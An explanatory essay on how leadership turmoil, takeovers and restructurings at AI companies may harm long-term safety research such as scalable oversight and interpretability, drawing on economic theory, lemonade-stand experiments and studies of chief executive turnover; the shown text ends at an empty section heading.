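# How governance turmoil at AI companies affects long-term safety research

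## Governance turmoil, long-term safety research and the ways one could harm the other

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models also employ many of the researchers who study how to keep such models safe. Some of this research supports products that ship within weeks, but some needs years, and whether it gets that time depends partly on who runs the company, who owns it and how its managers organize its teams. OpenAI is the usual example. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team meant to learn within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The board later dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, and by May 2024 both team leaders had resigned and the company had dissolved the team (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

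Testing whether leadership turmoil at an AI company destroys its long-term research requires definitions and a way to estimate what would have happened without the turmoil.

### Forms of turmoil

Governance turmoil means an abrupt change in who controls a company or in how it is organised. A leadership succession, in which one chief executive replaces another, counts as turmoil only if it is sudden or contested, and most are planned. In a change of control, decisive power passes to new owners or a new board, whether or not the chief executive changes. A restructuring can leave owners and executives in place while managers merge divisions, close teams, or convert the company to another legal form. If the new legal form also shifts power between owners, the restructuring is a change of control as well.

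DeepMind became part of Google in 2014, and in April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman lost his job in November 2023 and quickly got it back, and three board members who focused on safety lost their seats, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). A researcher who compared only OpenAI's chief executives before and after these events would miss the large change in its board.

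### What long-term safety research consumes

Long-term safety research here means research on making AI systems safe that needs several years of stable staff and resources and does not serve a product due soon. This excludes much of what companies call safety work, such as filters against abuse and tests before a release. The distinction is blurry, though. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, as Delaney and colleagues point out.

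Scalable oversight clearly belongs to long-term safety research. It is research into how a weaker supervisor can reliably check a stronger system. Current training methods rely on people's ability to judge a model's output. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for anyone to follow, so that people could no longer easily tell whether it was acting as they intended. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of a model argue and criticise each other's reasoning, and a person decides which has the better case. The hope is that judging an argument is easier than working out the answer. Another approach is to train a stronger model on the judgments of a weak model, which stands in for the human supervisor, and measure how well the stronger model does.

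This work is slow. Researchers were already defining the problem in 2016, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

The other programme is interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as trying to find out what a model has learned and what makes it act as it does, where other methods look only at its output. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity (a long list of numbers) as a combination of a few patterns from a much larger set. Researchers then try to work out what each pattern stands for. One pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, responds to phrases typical of online scams. Barez and colleagues trace modern interpretability work from studies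 of image models in 2017 to mid-2024, when researchers could apply sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They are still unsure whether the methods are good enough to catch the failures that matter most.

Such tools need a great deal of compute, the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train, run and study their models. For its first public toolkit, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as it had taken to train one of the models under study. The successor, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters to examine models with at most 27 billion. The work also required engineers with unusual skills. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* that,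 with a naive method, the computation for tools spanning several layers of a model grows with the square of the number of layers. The team wrote specialised code that reduced this to roughly linear growth, and split the tools across many devices to fit them in memory.

Both programmes also need access to unreleased models, though to different degrees. Testing the supervision of the strongest systems requires access to those systems, which companies keep to themselves for a time. Interpretability research depends less on this access, and Delaney and colleagues think universities are well suited to it because progress does not require the largest models.

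In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 report from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend, because there are more promising directions than people to pursue them. This may be changing, since the same report describes AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem. But in August 2026 Anthropic still named human researcher time as a bottleneck, and it chose to automate work in which an objective benchmark measures whether a fix succeeds. Scalable oversight has no such benchmark, so a mistaken human judge may accept an agent's errors. If agents do take over more of the work, a programme will depend less on keeping its researchers and more on keeping the chips that run the agents.

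### Three channels of harm

Attrition is the loss of researchers through resignation, dismissal or transfer to other work. Turmoil can cause it directly, when new managers dismiss people, or indirectly, when researchers stop believing that the company will let them finish their work. The obvious measure is headcount, but companies seldom publish how many people work on long-term safety, and a figure may rest on one insider's estimate, like the one Goldman reported for OpenAI in 2024. Tenure, the time staff have spent on the team, is a useful second measure. If a team of twenty replaces ten veterans with ten newcomers, its headcount stays the same, but it loses much of its knowledge of which experiments have already failed. The research group Epoch AI now keeps a public record of hiring, a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which is listed in its *Leading AI companies*.

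Reprioritisation is a decision to move staff, money or management attention from one line of research to another, and it can happen without anyone leaving. Observers usually look at whether a team still exists and what it publishes, but both can mislead. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, and OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A team's existence is an unreliable measure if outsiders and the company can disagree about it.

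Publication counts are an unreliable measure of how much safety research AI companies do. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, and found a marked fall in the safety share at Anthropic. A reader then pointed out that the count had missed many Anthropic safety posts that appear only on a separate website, which may explain some of the fall. Another reader objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the total needed to calculate a safety share is missing much of that work.

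Research priorities can also change without any turmoil. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how an interpretability team shifted its own aims towards tasks it could test on today's models. If a company reorganised in the same year as such a shift, an observer who saw only the change in published topics could easily blame the reorganisation.

Lost compute is the hardest harm to see from outside the company, because a team can keep its name, people and goals while its experiments wait in a queue. The natural measure is the team's share of the company's research compute, but almost nobody outside knows it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which the final training runs of released models took only 9.6%. Research groups compete for the rest, and outsiders learn how it is divided only if insiders talk,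 as half a dozen did to Fortune (2024) about the Superalignment team.

A team's share of compute can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. According to Epoch AI, compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Suppose a team holds a fixed amount of compute equal to 20% of the company's total, and the total triples every year. The team's share falls below 7% after one year and to about 2% after two. Ring-fencing means reserving money, staff or compute for one purpose so that managers cannot freely move it. Ring-fencing a fixed amount therefore protects the resources a team already has, but preserving its share as the company grows requires reserving a percentage.

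Staff losses and chip shortages reinforce each other. Researchers who cannot run experiments leave, and managers then see less reason to give chips to a depleted team. Outsiders who look into it later may be unable to tell which problem came first.

### Research lost and research moved

When a company dissolves a team, the team's work may stop or continue elsewhere. After OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, according to Goldman. Others took their expertise to new employers. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who also left OpenAI in 2024, both co-wrote the Anthropic report by Wen and colleagues on training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists two more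 former OpenAI employees as co-authors, Jeff Wu at Anthropic and William Saunders at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Economists who study patents measure these outcomes separately. The exit rate is the share of inventors who stop patenting altogether, and the separation rate is the share who move to another employer. A high separation rate with a low exit rate is bad for the company but may not affect the field.

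A researcher who changes employer still leaves behind unfinished code and, more seriously, access to the old employer's unreleased models. If the most safety-minded people gather at one company, its rivals may keep building powerful systems with fewer staff who know how to examine them. So it matters whether a claim that turmoil cut safety research is about one company or the whole world. A claim about the world needs much more evidence, because it requires tracking what the people who left did next.

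### What would have happened anyway

Suppose company A has 40 long-term safety researchers before a boardroom fight and 28 a year later. The fight caused the whole drop of 12 only if the company would otherwise have kept all 40. Nobody can observe company A without the fight, so investigators look for a similar company that didn't have one.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (turmoil) | 40 | 28 | −12 |
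| Company B (no turmoil) | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −7 |

After the fight, A had 17 fewer researchers than B, but it already had 10 fewer before the fight began, so comparing the companies only afterwards would overstate the loss. Difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) call arguably the most popular design of its kind in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, subtracts B's change from A's: (28 − 40) − (45 − 50) = −7. On this estimate, A lost seven researchers because of the fight and would have lost the other five anyway.

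The result assumes parallel trends, meaning that A would have changed as B did without the fight. B's change can be measured as a percentage or as a number of researchers. B lost 10% of its researchers. If A had also lost 10%, it would have kept 36, so the estimated loss from the fight is eight researchers. Using the number B lost instead changes the estimate only slightly here, but the difference is larger when the companies differ greatly in size.

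Selection is the more serious difficulty, because companies that undergo turmoil may already have differed from those that do not. This is a particular concern at AI companies, where a dispute over safety can cause both the boardroom fight and the resignations. When Leike resigned, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership "for quite some time". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, told Goldman that he had started to consider leaving before the board crisis. Departures like these might have happened without any crisis, though perhaps later and in smaller numbers.

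Investigators usually check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before the event. This check helps, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) warns that trends can be parallel beforehand and still diverge afterwards for reasons unrelated to the event. The lecture notes *ECON 730* list a further condition, that nobody acts on the event before it happens. Takeover rumours can violate this condition. If researchers leave because of them, the "before" figure is already too low and the estimate misses part of the harm.

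The comparison can also mislead in an industry with so few employers, because people who leave one company may join the company it is compared with. Suppose four of the people who left A went to B. Without them, B would have ended with 41 researchers, a fall of nine, and the estimated effect on A would drop from seven researchers to three.

### How far drug and technology companies can stand in

Most of the statistical evidence on turmoil and research comes from other industries, including studies of drug company mergers, because those industries leave long records. A patent has a date, an owner and named inventors, so an economist can follow one person through several employers. A drug launch marks the end of a project that outsiders could watch for years. Both are imperfect measures even in those industries, since the number of patents is a poor guide to their value. They are weaker still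 as proxies for safety findings, which may take the form of a paper, a blog post, a quiet change to a training procedure, or the discovery that a promising method fails. Delaney and colleagues, who found 80 relevant papers from three companies between January 2022 and July 2024, note that a company might not publish a result because it may help competitors, it may have national security implications, or nobody may want to write it up.

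A deeper difference is revenue. The new owner of a drug company has reason to keep a promising compound because of its expected sales, but long-term safety research seldom earns anything directly. Delaney and colleagues identify three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness to their products. They note that methods such as debate are too undeveloped to help the systems now on sale. New management would therefore probably cut such work sooner than a drug in trials, so the record from drug companies may understate the danger to long-term safety research.

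However, safety researchers can take much of what they know to a rival company, as happened with weak-to-strong supervision, so one company's loss is more likely to be only a transfer within the field. A chemist who leaves a company, by contrast, cannot take a half-tested compound that the company has patented.

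## What economic theory and laboratory experiments predict

Two of the main arguments that turmoil harms long projects came out of a dispute among economists about hostile takeovers, which are purchases that the target company's managers oppose. Many American companies faced them in the 1980s. Shareholders who sold usually profited, and economists disagreed about where their gains came from.

### Promises that the new owners never made

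*Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) starts from the fact that companies leave many of their promises to staff unwritten. Nobody can foresee every situation in a long career, so a complete contract would cost too much to write. But employees need some assurance before they spend years learning skills that are worth less at other companies, so the company offers an implicit contract, an unwritten promise to reward the effort later, which no court will enforce.

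The promise suits both sides at first, but shareholders may later gain by breaking it, for instance by firing older workers who accepted low pay when young in return for high pay now. The managers who made the promise usually keep it, perhaps because a reputation for honesty helps them hire. Shleifer and Summers doubt that this is the only reason, and think companies deliberately promote people who feel bound to their colleagues, often after 20 or 30 years in the firm. A hostile buyer can replace those managers with people who owe the staff nothing, and then profit from breaking the promises.

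These gains can be large. Shleifer and Summers imagine a company with $100 of yearly sales that pays 14 workers $5 each and spends $20 on materials. Its profit is $10 a year, and it is worth $100. If it overpays its staff by 5%, profit falls by $3.50 a year and the company loses 35% of its value. If it instead spends half its profit every year on projects worth half what they cost, it loses only 25%. A buyer can therefore gain more by cutting pay slightly than by ending serious waste, so a higher share price after a takeover is poor evidence that the company works better.

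A safety researcher who spends years learning one company's models and internal tools is making the kind of investment that Shleifer and Summers describe. The unwritten promises to that researcher concern time and compute as well as pay, and new managers can take compute back without breaching any contract. The damage may also spread to other companies. In one of the paper's scenarios, workers at other firms see what happened, become less loyal and demand higher wages. Researchers at a rival AI company might likewise avoid four-year projects or ask for written guarantees.

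The argument fits a company that changes hands better than one that reinstates its old chief executive, who personally made the promises. It may also understate the trouble a takeover causes. Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) found that two to three years after the hostile takeovers in their sample, raiders, investment companies and management buyout teams controlled only 20% of the assets. Such buyers often held assets only until they could sell them to corporations with similar businesses, so the people running a four-year programme might have to persuade two sets of new owners to support it.

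### Cuts made out of fear

Stein (1988) argues in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* that the threat of a takeover can do harm even if no takeover happens. Shareholders know less about the company than its managers do, so they may undervalue it when profits dip temporarily, and a raider can then buy it cheaply. Managers who fear this sacrifice long-term investments to keep current profits up. The size of the effect depends on what shareholders believe, how much inside information raiders have, and how badly managers want to keep control.

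*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) uses a second model to show that this can happen even when investors are rational. Managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by skipping a worthwhile investment. Investors cannot see how much a company does this, but they know it happens and mark down reported earnings accordingly. Managers continue even though investors aren't misled, because a manager who stopped would report lower earnings and investors would still mark them down.

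Stein's solution gives the lowest return, h, at which managers will still invest:

1 + h = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × (1 + πα / r)

Here r is the return that shareholders require, π is the yearly chance that a takeover forces managers to sell their shares at the current price, and α is how much an extra dollar of earnings today raises investors' forecast for each later year. If π is zero, managers accept any project that returns at least r. If r is 10%, π is 10% and α is 0.2, they reject any project that returns less than about 47%.

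Companies first cut the investments that outsiders cannot see. A new factory is easy to identify, but extra attention to customers looks like an ordinary running cost. As Stein notes, companies report research spending separately, which gives some protection to research as a whole. Individual programmes get little protection, since an AI company could halve its spending on long-term safety research, put the money into its next model and report the same total.

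Young companies should feel less of this pressure, because investors can infer little about their future from current earnings. With α at zero, the required return in the example drops to 22%. Loss-making AI companies may not benefit, because their investors can watch revenue growth and model releases instead. π can also stand for a company's need to sell new shares, and AI companies need a great deal of outside money to build large models.

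*The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models managers who underinvest on purpose when they know that a setback will soon pass, because higher earnings signal financial strength. Research cuts after a crisis may therefore come even from companies that could easily have afforded to continue the work.

### Effort follows what managers measure

Managers can also redirect research without cutting anything, by changing what they reward. Suppose an employee has two tasks and limited attention, and the manager can measure results on only one of them. Without a bonus, the employee will do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as the manager asks. Once the manager pays a bonus for the measured task, time spent on the other task reduces the employee's pay, so the employee gives it less attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent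 Analyses*, use this reasoning to explain why an employer may prefer to pay a fixed wage even when a good measure exists and staff respond strongly to bonuses.

Their model does not cover takeovers, so applying it to turmoil requires assuming that new managers, who cannot yet judge unfinished work or the people doing it, rely more on numbers than their predecessors did. That is plausible but needs evidence. If it is true, safety researchers will tend to move from scalable oversight, which has no objective benchmark, to work that has one.

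### Paying people to risk failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies how an employer can get someone to try an approach that will probably fail. In each of the model's two periods, the employee can shirk, use a familiar method with a known chance of success, or try a new one with an unknown chance. The new method is initially less likely to succeed than the familiar one, but if it succeeds in the first period, it is more likely to succeed in the second.

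Ederer and Manso (2013) built a game from this model in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* A prospector has two rounds and two mountains. The first mountain yields 100 gold nuggets half the time. The second has a 35% chance of being rich, in which case it yields 100 nuggets every time, and otherwise it yields nothing. Staying on the first mountain brings an average of 100 nuggets over the two rounds. Trying the second mountain, and going back after a failure, brings an average of 35 in the first round and 67.5 in the second, or 102.5 in total. Exploring brings more only because the prospector gets a second round even after a failure. If a first failure ended the game, exploring would bring 70 nuggets on average and staying on the first mountain would bring 75.

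The way the employer pays also affects whether the prospector explores, because the unknown mountain costs the prospector slightly more to work. If the prospector gets 10% of the gold from both rounds, playing safe leaves 9.5 nuggets after costs and exploring leaves about 9.1. If the prospector gets 10% of the second round's gold only, exploring leaves about 5.6 and the best alternative leaves 4.75. Of the 30 people who played under both schemes, nine explored when paid a share of both rounds and 24 explored when paid a share of the second only.

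In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for early success, does not penalize early failure, and pays well for late success. An employee therefore earns more by failing first and succeeding later than by doing the reverse. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may reward early failure, because that failure is good evidence that the employee tried the method.

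The long contract works only if the employer will still honour it in the second period. Manso proves that a series of short contracts cannot match it, and that if the new method is costly enough for the employee, no series of short contracts can induce exploration at all. Paying for immediate success encourages the employee to use the familiar method, while paying for immediate failure encourages shirking. For routine work, short contracts do just as well as long ones. When nobody knows who will run a company in three years, nobody can make a believable three-year promise, and this is the strongest theoretical reason to expect turmoil to hurt long-term research more than product work.

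People may avoid risks even when their employer explicitly tolerates failure. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches with a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year, and the team's leader explained that too many failures would have made the bank less accepting of the team.

### Lemonade and the threat of dismissal

In Ederer and Manso's main experiment, each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Participants chose the location, price, colour, and lemon and sugar content, which allowed more than six million combinations. In a letter to participants, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and admitted to never having tried another location. The school was the most profitable location, but only for participants who also changed the recipe and lowered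 the price. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five pay schemes, which paid in an experimental currency called francs.

| Pay scheme | Participants | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Participants at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from rounds 11–20 | 47 | 82% | 80% |
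| The same, with dismissal after round 10 if profits so far are below 800 francs | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with dismissal and 250 francs in severance pay | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The threat of dismissal eliminated most of the benefit of paying for late success. Anyone could reach 800 francs by following the old manager's letter, so the way to avoid dismissal was to follow it rather than explore. Strongly risk-averse participants did worst under the threat. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants wrote that the threat had forced them to concentrate on the business district.

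The evidence that severance pay helps is weaker than it looks in the table. The last column leaves out the people who lost their stands after round 10, 13 of them without severance pay and 21 with it. When Ederer and Manso included everyone, using the last location each person chose in the first ten rounds, the threat of dismissal still clearly did harm, but the gain from severance pay was no longer statistically significant.

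### The quiet life

People on the fixed wage could explore without losing pay, but 40% of them still failed to end up at the school. They spent an average of 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 seconds for those whose pay depended on the later rounds, and they kept poorer records. Many wrote that they had tried to get through the experiment with as little effort as possible.

The main objection to protecting managers is that those whose jobs are safe may prefer a quiet life to the work and conflict that new projects bring. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny describe how managers can protect their own jobs by steering the company into investments that make them costly to replace. They can then extract higher pay, more perks and more freedom over strategy. Shleifer has therefore helped develop the arguments both for and against protecting managers. The economist Michael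 Jensen went further and argued that pressure from investors disciplines managers. In Stein's summary of this view, managers who complain about short-term pressure mostly want to keep running their companies as they please.

Replacing managers can also free resources from work that ought to stop. In Lambrecht and Myers's model in *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment*, managers of a declining business close it too late if left alone, and a takeover can release the capital. Something similar could happen in a laboratory, where researchers who have spent three years on a method have reasons to continue even after the evidence has turned against it. If researchers are scarce, continuing a failed programme also keeps them from working on a better one.

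Which theory is right therefore depends on whether new managers can tell a failing programme from an unfinished one. Stein points out that a fall in investment after a buyout fits both theories, because Jensen would expect bad projects to be cut and Stein would expect some good ones to be cut too. Jensen's argument is weaker for long-term safety research, because a newcomer judging a half-finished project on debate between AI models has no sales forecast or clinical trial to consult, and is likely to cut some good projects and keep some bad ones.

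### How yearly risk adds up

In the lemonade experiment, people were dismissed only for low profits, so they could protect themselves by playing safe. A merger or a boardroom fight may end a project even if it is going well. Researchers can guard against that risk by choosing shorter projects, but not by being cautious.

Suppose a programme produces value only if it survives to completion, and each year there is a chance q that a disruption ends it. Its chance of surviving T years is then (1 − q)^T. If q rises from 10% to 30%, a one-year programme's chance of survival falls from 90% to 70%, and a four-year programme's falls from about 66% (0.9⁴) to about 24% (0.7⁴). This rise in q cuts the one-year programme's expected value by about 22% and the four-year programme's by about 63%.

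The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, that an unfinished programme is worth nothing and that nobody restarts it. Relaxing any of these softens the result:

- **Partial value.** If each finished year secures a quarter of the programme's value, the expected value falls from 77% of the total to 44%. Interpretability is probably closer to this case, since teams can release tools as they go.
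- **A single bad year.** If the risk is 30% for one year and then returns to 10%, the chance of survival falls only to 51%.
- **Restarts.** If the team can begin again from nothing after each disruption, it always finishes in the end, but the average time it needs rises from a little over five years to about ten and a half.

A higher risk of disruption also changes what people choose to start. Suppose a four-year programme is worth nothing if disrupted, while a disruption to a series of one-year projects ends the series but leaves finished projects intact. At a yearly risk of 10%, the long programme is the better choice only if it is worth at least 4.7 times as much as one short project. At 30%, it must be worth at least 7.4 times as much. Long programmes could therefore become rare because people start fewer of them, even if managers cancel none.

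### What the records should show

If fear of a takeover causes research to shrink, the decline should begin once a takeover looks likely, while the old managers are still in charge. If broken promises are the cause, the losses should come after the takeover and fall most heavily on long-serving staff. Researchers need several years of records from before the takeover to distinguish these explanations, and they can apply the same test of timing when studying new chief executives.

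Within one company, governance turmoil should harm long projects more than short ones. An equal cut to projects of every length would be evidence against both Manso's model and the survival calculation. If managers also reward what they can measure, the number of patents or papers may stay the same while the share in untried areas falls.

If Jensen's side of the argument is right, however, the cancelled projects should be mostly the poor ones, and the people and money they release should achieve more elsewhere. Drug company records allow a partial check, because they show what kinds of project the new owners stopped and what the company developed afterwards.

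Security should help research most when it comes with a reward for late success. The fixed-wage group, which had only security, did worse than the group that had both. Economists can look for the same difference outside the laboratory by studying long-term research grants and legal defences against takeovers.

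## Studies of chief executive changes and corporate research

A chief executive who plans to retire in two years has a reason to cut research even if nobody threatens to take over the company. Research spending lowers this year's profit, and often the chief executive's bonus, but the results will come after they leave. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, found that companies spent less on research and development (R&D) shortly before their chief executives left. If that is usual, a successor starts with an artificially low R&D budget and can look good just by restoring the old one.

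Other economists doubted it. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected the same cuts, because executives' bonuses depended heavily on accounting profits, but found that R&D spending tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years. Murphy and Zimmerman argued in 1993 that where spending did fall before a departure, the cause was poor performance, which leads a company both to cut research and to look for a new chief executive.

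The same selection problem complicates any study of what happens after a company changes its chief executive. The trade publication PharmaVoice reports that recent chief executive changes at large drug companies have often followed expiring patents, stronger competition or poor results. Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs when it announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down.

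### More patents under new chief executives

Bereskin and Hsu (2011), in *New Dogs New Tricks*, tried to avoid this problem by using the chief executive's age. Turning 65 makes a chief executive more likely to leave whatever is happening in the company's laboratories, so turnover predicted by age should not reflect trouble there. They used 14,982 yearly records of listed US companies from 1993 to 2005, and a new chief executive took over in 8.6% of them. They estimated the chance of a change in each year from the chief executive's age, whether that age was 64 or 65, and the company's size, research spending and recent performance. They then tested whether companies with a higher predicted chance of a change went on to obtain more patents.

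On this estimate, a new chief executive raised the number of patents over the next five years by 106%. Citations of those patents, a rough guide to their importance, rose by 273%, and patents per dollar of research spending rose by 360%.

These numbers are too large to take at face value, since much of what a laboratory patents in a new chief executive's first years comes from projects that began earlier. They are also imprecise. The 106% comes from a coefficient of 0.721 on a logarithmic scale (e^0.721 ≈ 2.06) with a standard error of 0.398, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6% to a rise of 349%. Because the scale is the logarithm of one plus the number of patents, a percentage can also exaggerate a small change. In at least half of the yearly records, the company obtained no patents over the following five years, and for such a company a "106% rise" means going from zero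 patents to about one.

The method also requires that a chief executive's age affects patents only by making a departure more likely, which is doubtful. Dechow and Sloan argued that chief executives near retirement manage research differently while still in office, and older chief executives may run a different kind of company. Bereskin and Hsu also let the effect vary with share-price volatility and executive pay. Those estimates imply that a company with an unusually steady share price and no stock options for its chief executive would obtain about fifteen times as many patents after a change of chief executive. The same table gives results for five-year patents and five-year citations that are identical to three decimal places, which is almost certainly a mistake.

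Even a flawless study that used age to predict departures would mostly capture retirements. Most retirements are planned, so they provide little evidence about governance turmoil. Bereskin and Hsu looked separately at forced departures and found no clear effect, but they had only about 90 cases. They estimated that forced changes led to roughly 30% fewer patents than other changes, with a range from 58% fewer to 15% more, which doesn't rule out serious harm. In another test that compared each company with the typical company in its industry that year, the harm from forced departures was statistically significant.

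The difference between insiders and outsiders was much clearer. Outsiders, meaning those who had been at the company for less than a year, brought far fewer patents than insiders, enough to erase the whole gain from turnover. Bereskin and Hsu suggest that this may be because insiders know the company's technology better, though boards that hire outsiders may also watch spending more closely.

*Bringing in Changes* (Bereskin and Hsu, 2014), a later working paper, keeps these main findings and adds a check on companies whose chief executives died suddenly, where the findings also held. A sudden death is better evidence than a birthday because it is much harder to argue that the state of the company's research caused it.

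Ahmad, Farag and Wang (2023), in *Do new CEOs really care about innovation?*, similarly found that new chief executives at Chinese listed companies between 2008 and 2019 got more and better patents out of their companies' research. The effect was stronger for those who had worked overseas or had many years left in their careers. The study used difference-in-differences and relied on changes of chief executive that the companies' own circumstances had not caused.

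The finding about careers fits Manso's argument that people explore more when they expect to still be there for the reward. It fits less well with another result from Bereskin and Hsu, who found smaller gains when the previous chief executive had served a long time. They treat the predecessor's tenure as a sign of how long the successor can expect to stay, and conclude that secure chief executives prefer a quiet life. Another explanation may be that companies are harder to change after one person has run them for decades.

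### Outsiders and the research quotient

Cummings and Knott (2018), in *Outside CEOs and innovation*, judged research by its effect on revenue instead of by patents. Their "research quotient" is roughly the percentage by which a company's revenue rises when it spends 1% more on R&D and changes nothing else. At a company with a quotient of 0.1, spending 10% more on research would raise revenue by about 1%.

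One study found that research productivity declined under outside chief executives compared with insiders. The decline was greater at companies that did a lot of research and under outsiders whose experience was in more distant industries. According to Chatain, an editor at the journal that published the study, productivity fell five years after the appointment. Outsiders from very similar industries, or from companies with high research productivity, were less likely to bring a decline.

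Cummings and Knott got the idea from interviews with chief technology officers, who recalled that their companies had begun to treat research as an expense rather than an investment soon after a new chief executive arrived. In Chatain's account, a chief executive who does not understand the technology judges research by standard financial measures and by whether some part of the business needs it now. Speculative projects do badly on both. Cutting them makes the company look more efficient for a while and often raises its share price, but the damage appears years later.

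That delay may explain part of the disagreement with the patent studies. Counting patents for three years after an appointment could capture the early efficiency but miss the later decline.

Whether a chief executive is an outsider may matter less than whether they can judge research. Bostan and Mian (2019), in *Inventor Chief Executive Officers and Firm Innovation*, found that companies led by inventors had better patents and tolerated failure more. However, Custódio, Ferreira and Matos (2017) found that chief executives with general managerial skills produced more patents, which is evidence against the view that only specialists can manage research. The two findings could both hold if generalists are good at getting patents out of a laboratory but worse at choosing work that later proves valuable, though neither study tests this.

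New chief executives may also get help from their staff. *Artificial Intelligence, CEO Turnover, and Exploration Orientation in Firm Innovation* reports that companies which had hired more people with AI skills did more exploratory work after a change of chief executive. The proposed reason is that these companies were better at handling the large amount of information new chief executives face, and less prone to short-term thinking. But companies that hire such people may also be better managed in other ways, which could explain the result.

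Cummings and Knott recommend tying pay strongly to long-term results, in the hope of attracting people who are confident managing research. At an AI company, this would protect only research that eventually earns money. If a new chief executive closed a long-term safety programme and sales did not suffer, the research quotient would stay the same or improve.

### When a chief executive dies

Economists study executive deaths because they change a company's leadership without a decision by the board. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, collected data on 449 such deaths at listed US companies between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 152 were sudden and 297 followed an illness or other signs of poor health. They compared each company with others of similar size in the same industry, from the last financial year before the death to two years after it.

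After chief executives died suddenly, their companies' R&D spending hardly changed on average. For profits, large rises and falls cancelled out in the average, as some companies did much better after the death and others much worse. This does not seem to have happened with R&D spending, since its changes varied no more at these companies than at comparison companies. However, only 49 of the companies had usable R&D figures, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

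When chief executives died after an illness, R&D spending at the 86 companies with data fell slightly compared with similar companies, though the fall was not statistically significant at the usual level. Half of the illnesses with a known start date lasted more than 137 days. Jenter and colleagues point out that some companies may cut back while the chief executive is ill, while others may use the time to prepare. If the fall is real, months of doubt about who is in charge may be worse for research budgets than a sudden death.

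The deaths of founders had larger effects. Lee, Kim and Bae (2020), in *Founder CEOs and innovation*, studied sudden deaths between 1979 and 2002 and found that replacing a founder with a professional manager cut a company's citation-weighted patents by 43.8%. They found no evidence that founders spend more on research. But inventors left after the change, and companies run by professional managers did less exploratory work. These companies produced fewer of both the very best and the very worst patents, as one would expect if they took fewer risks.

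Fitzgerald (2022), in *'Til death do us part*, examined 212 founders who died or became too ill to continue, and paired each company with a similar one that kept its founder. The companies that lost their founders later produced about 10% fewer patents of their own, though they spent similar amounts on R&D. They also became 50% more likely to buy other companies, largely to obtain technology, and ended up worth about as much as the companies that kept their founders.

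Weighting by citations explains some of the gap between 10% and 43.8% if output of the best patents falls most, but the samples and methods also differ. Fitzgerald's comparison group includes only founders who stayed for at least three more years, and founders may be more likely to stay when things are going well. That would exaggerate the loss, though the results were similar when he required two years or five.

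Both studies of founders describe research that got worse without a drop in its budget, so an outsider who tracked only an AI company's research spending could miss the harm. The founders in these studies never came back, whereas OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman soon returned.

Studies of chief executives' deaths are also limited as evidence about turmoil because they measure the effect of losing a person but not of the conflict, which could be more damaging. When a chief executive dies, nobody has to take sides, and the successor has no particular reason to undo the dead person's policies. In a boardroom fight, however, a research programme may become associated with the losing side.

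### Projects that depend on their sponsor

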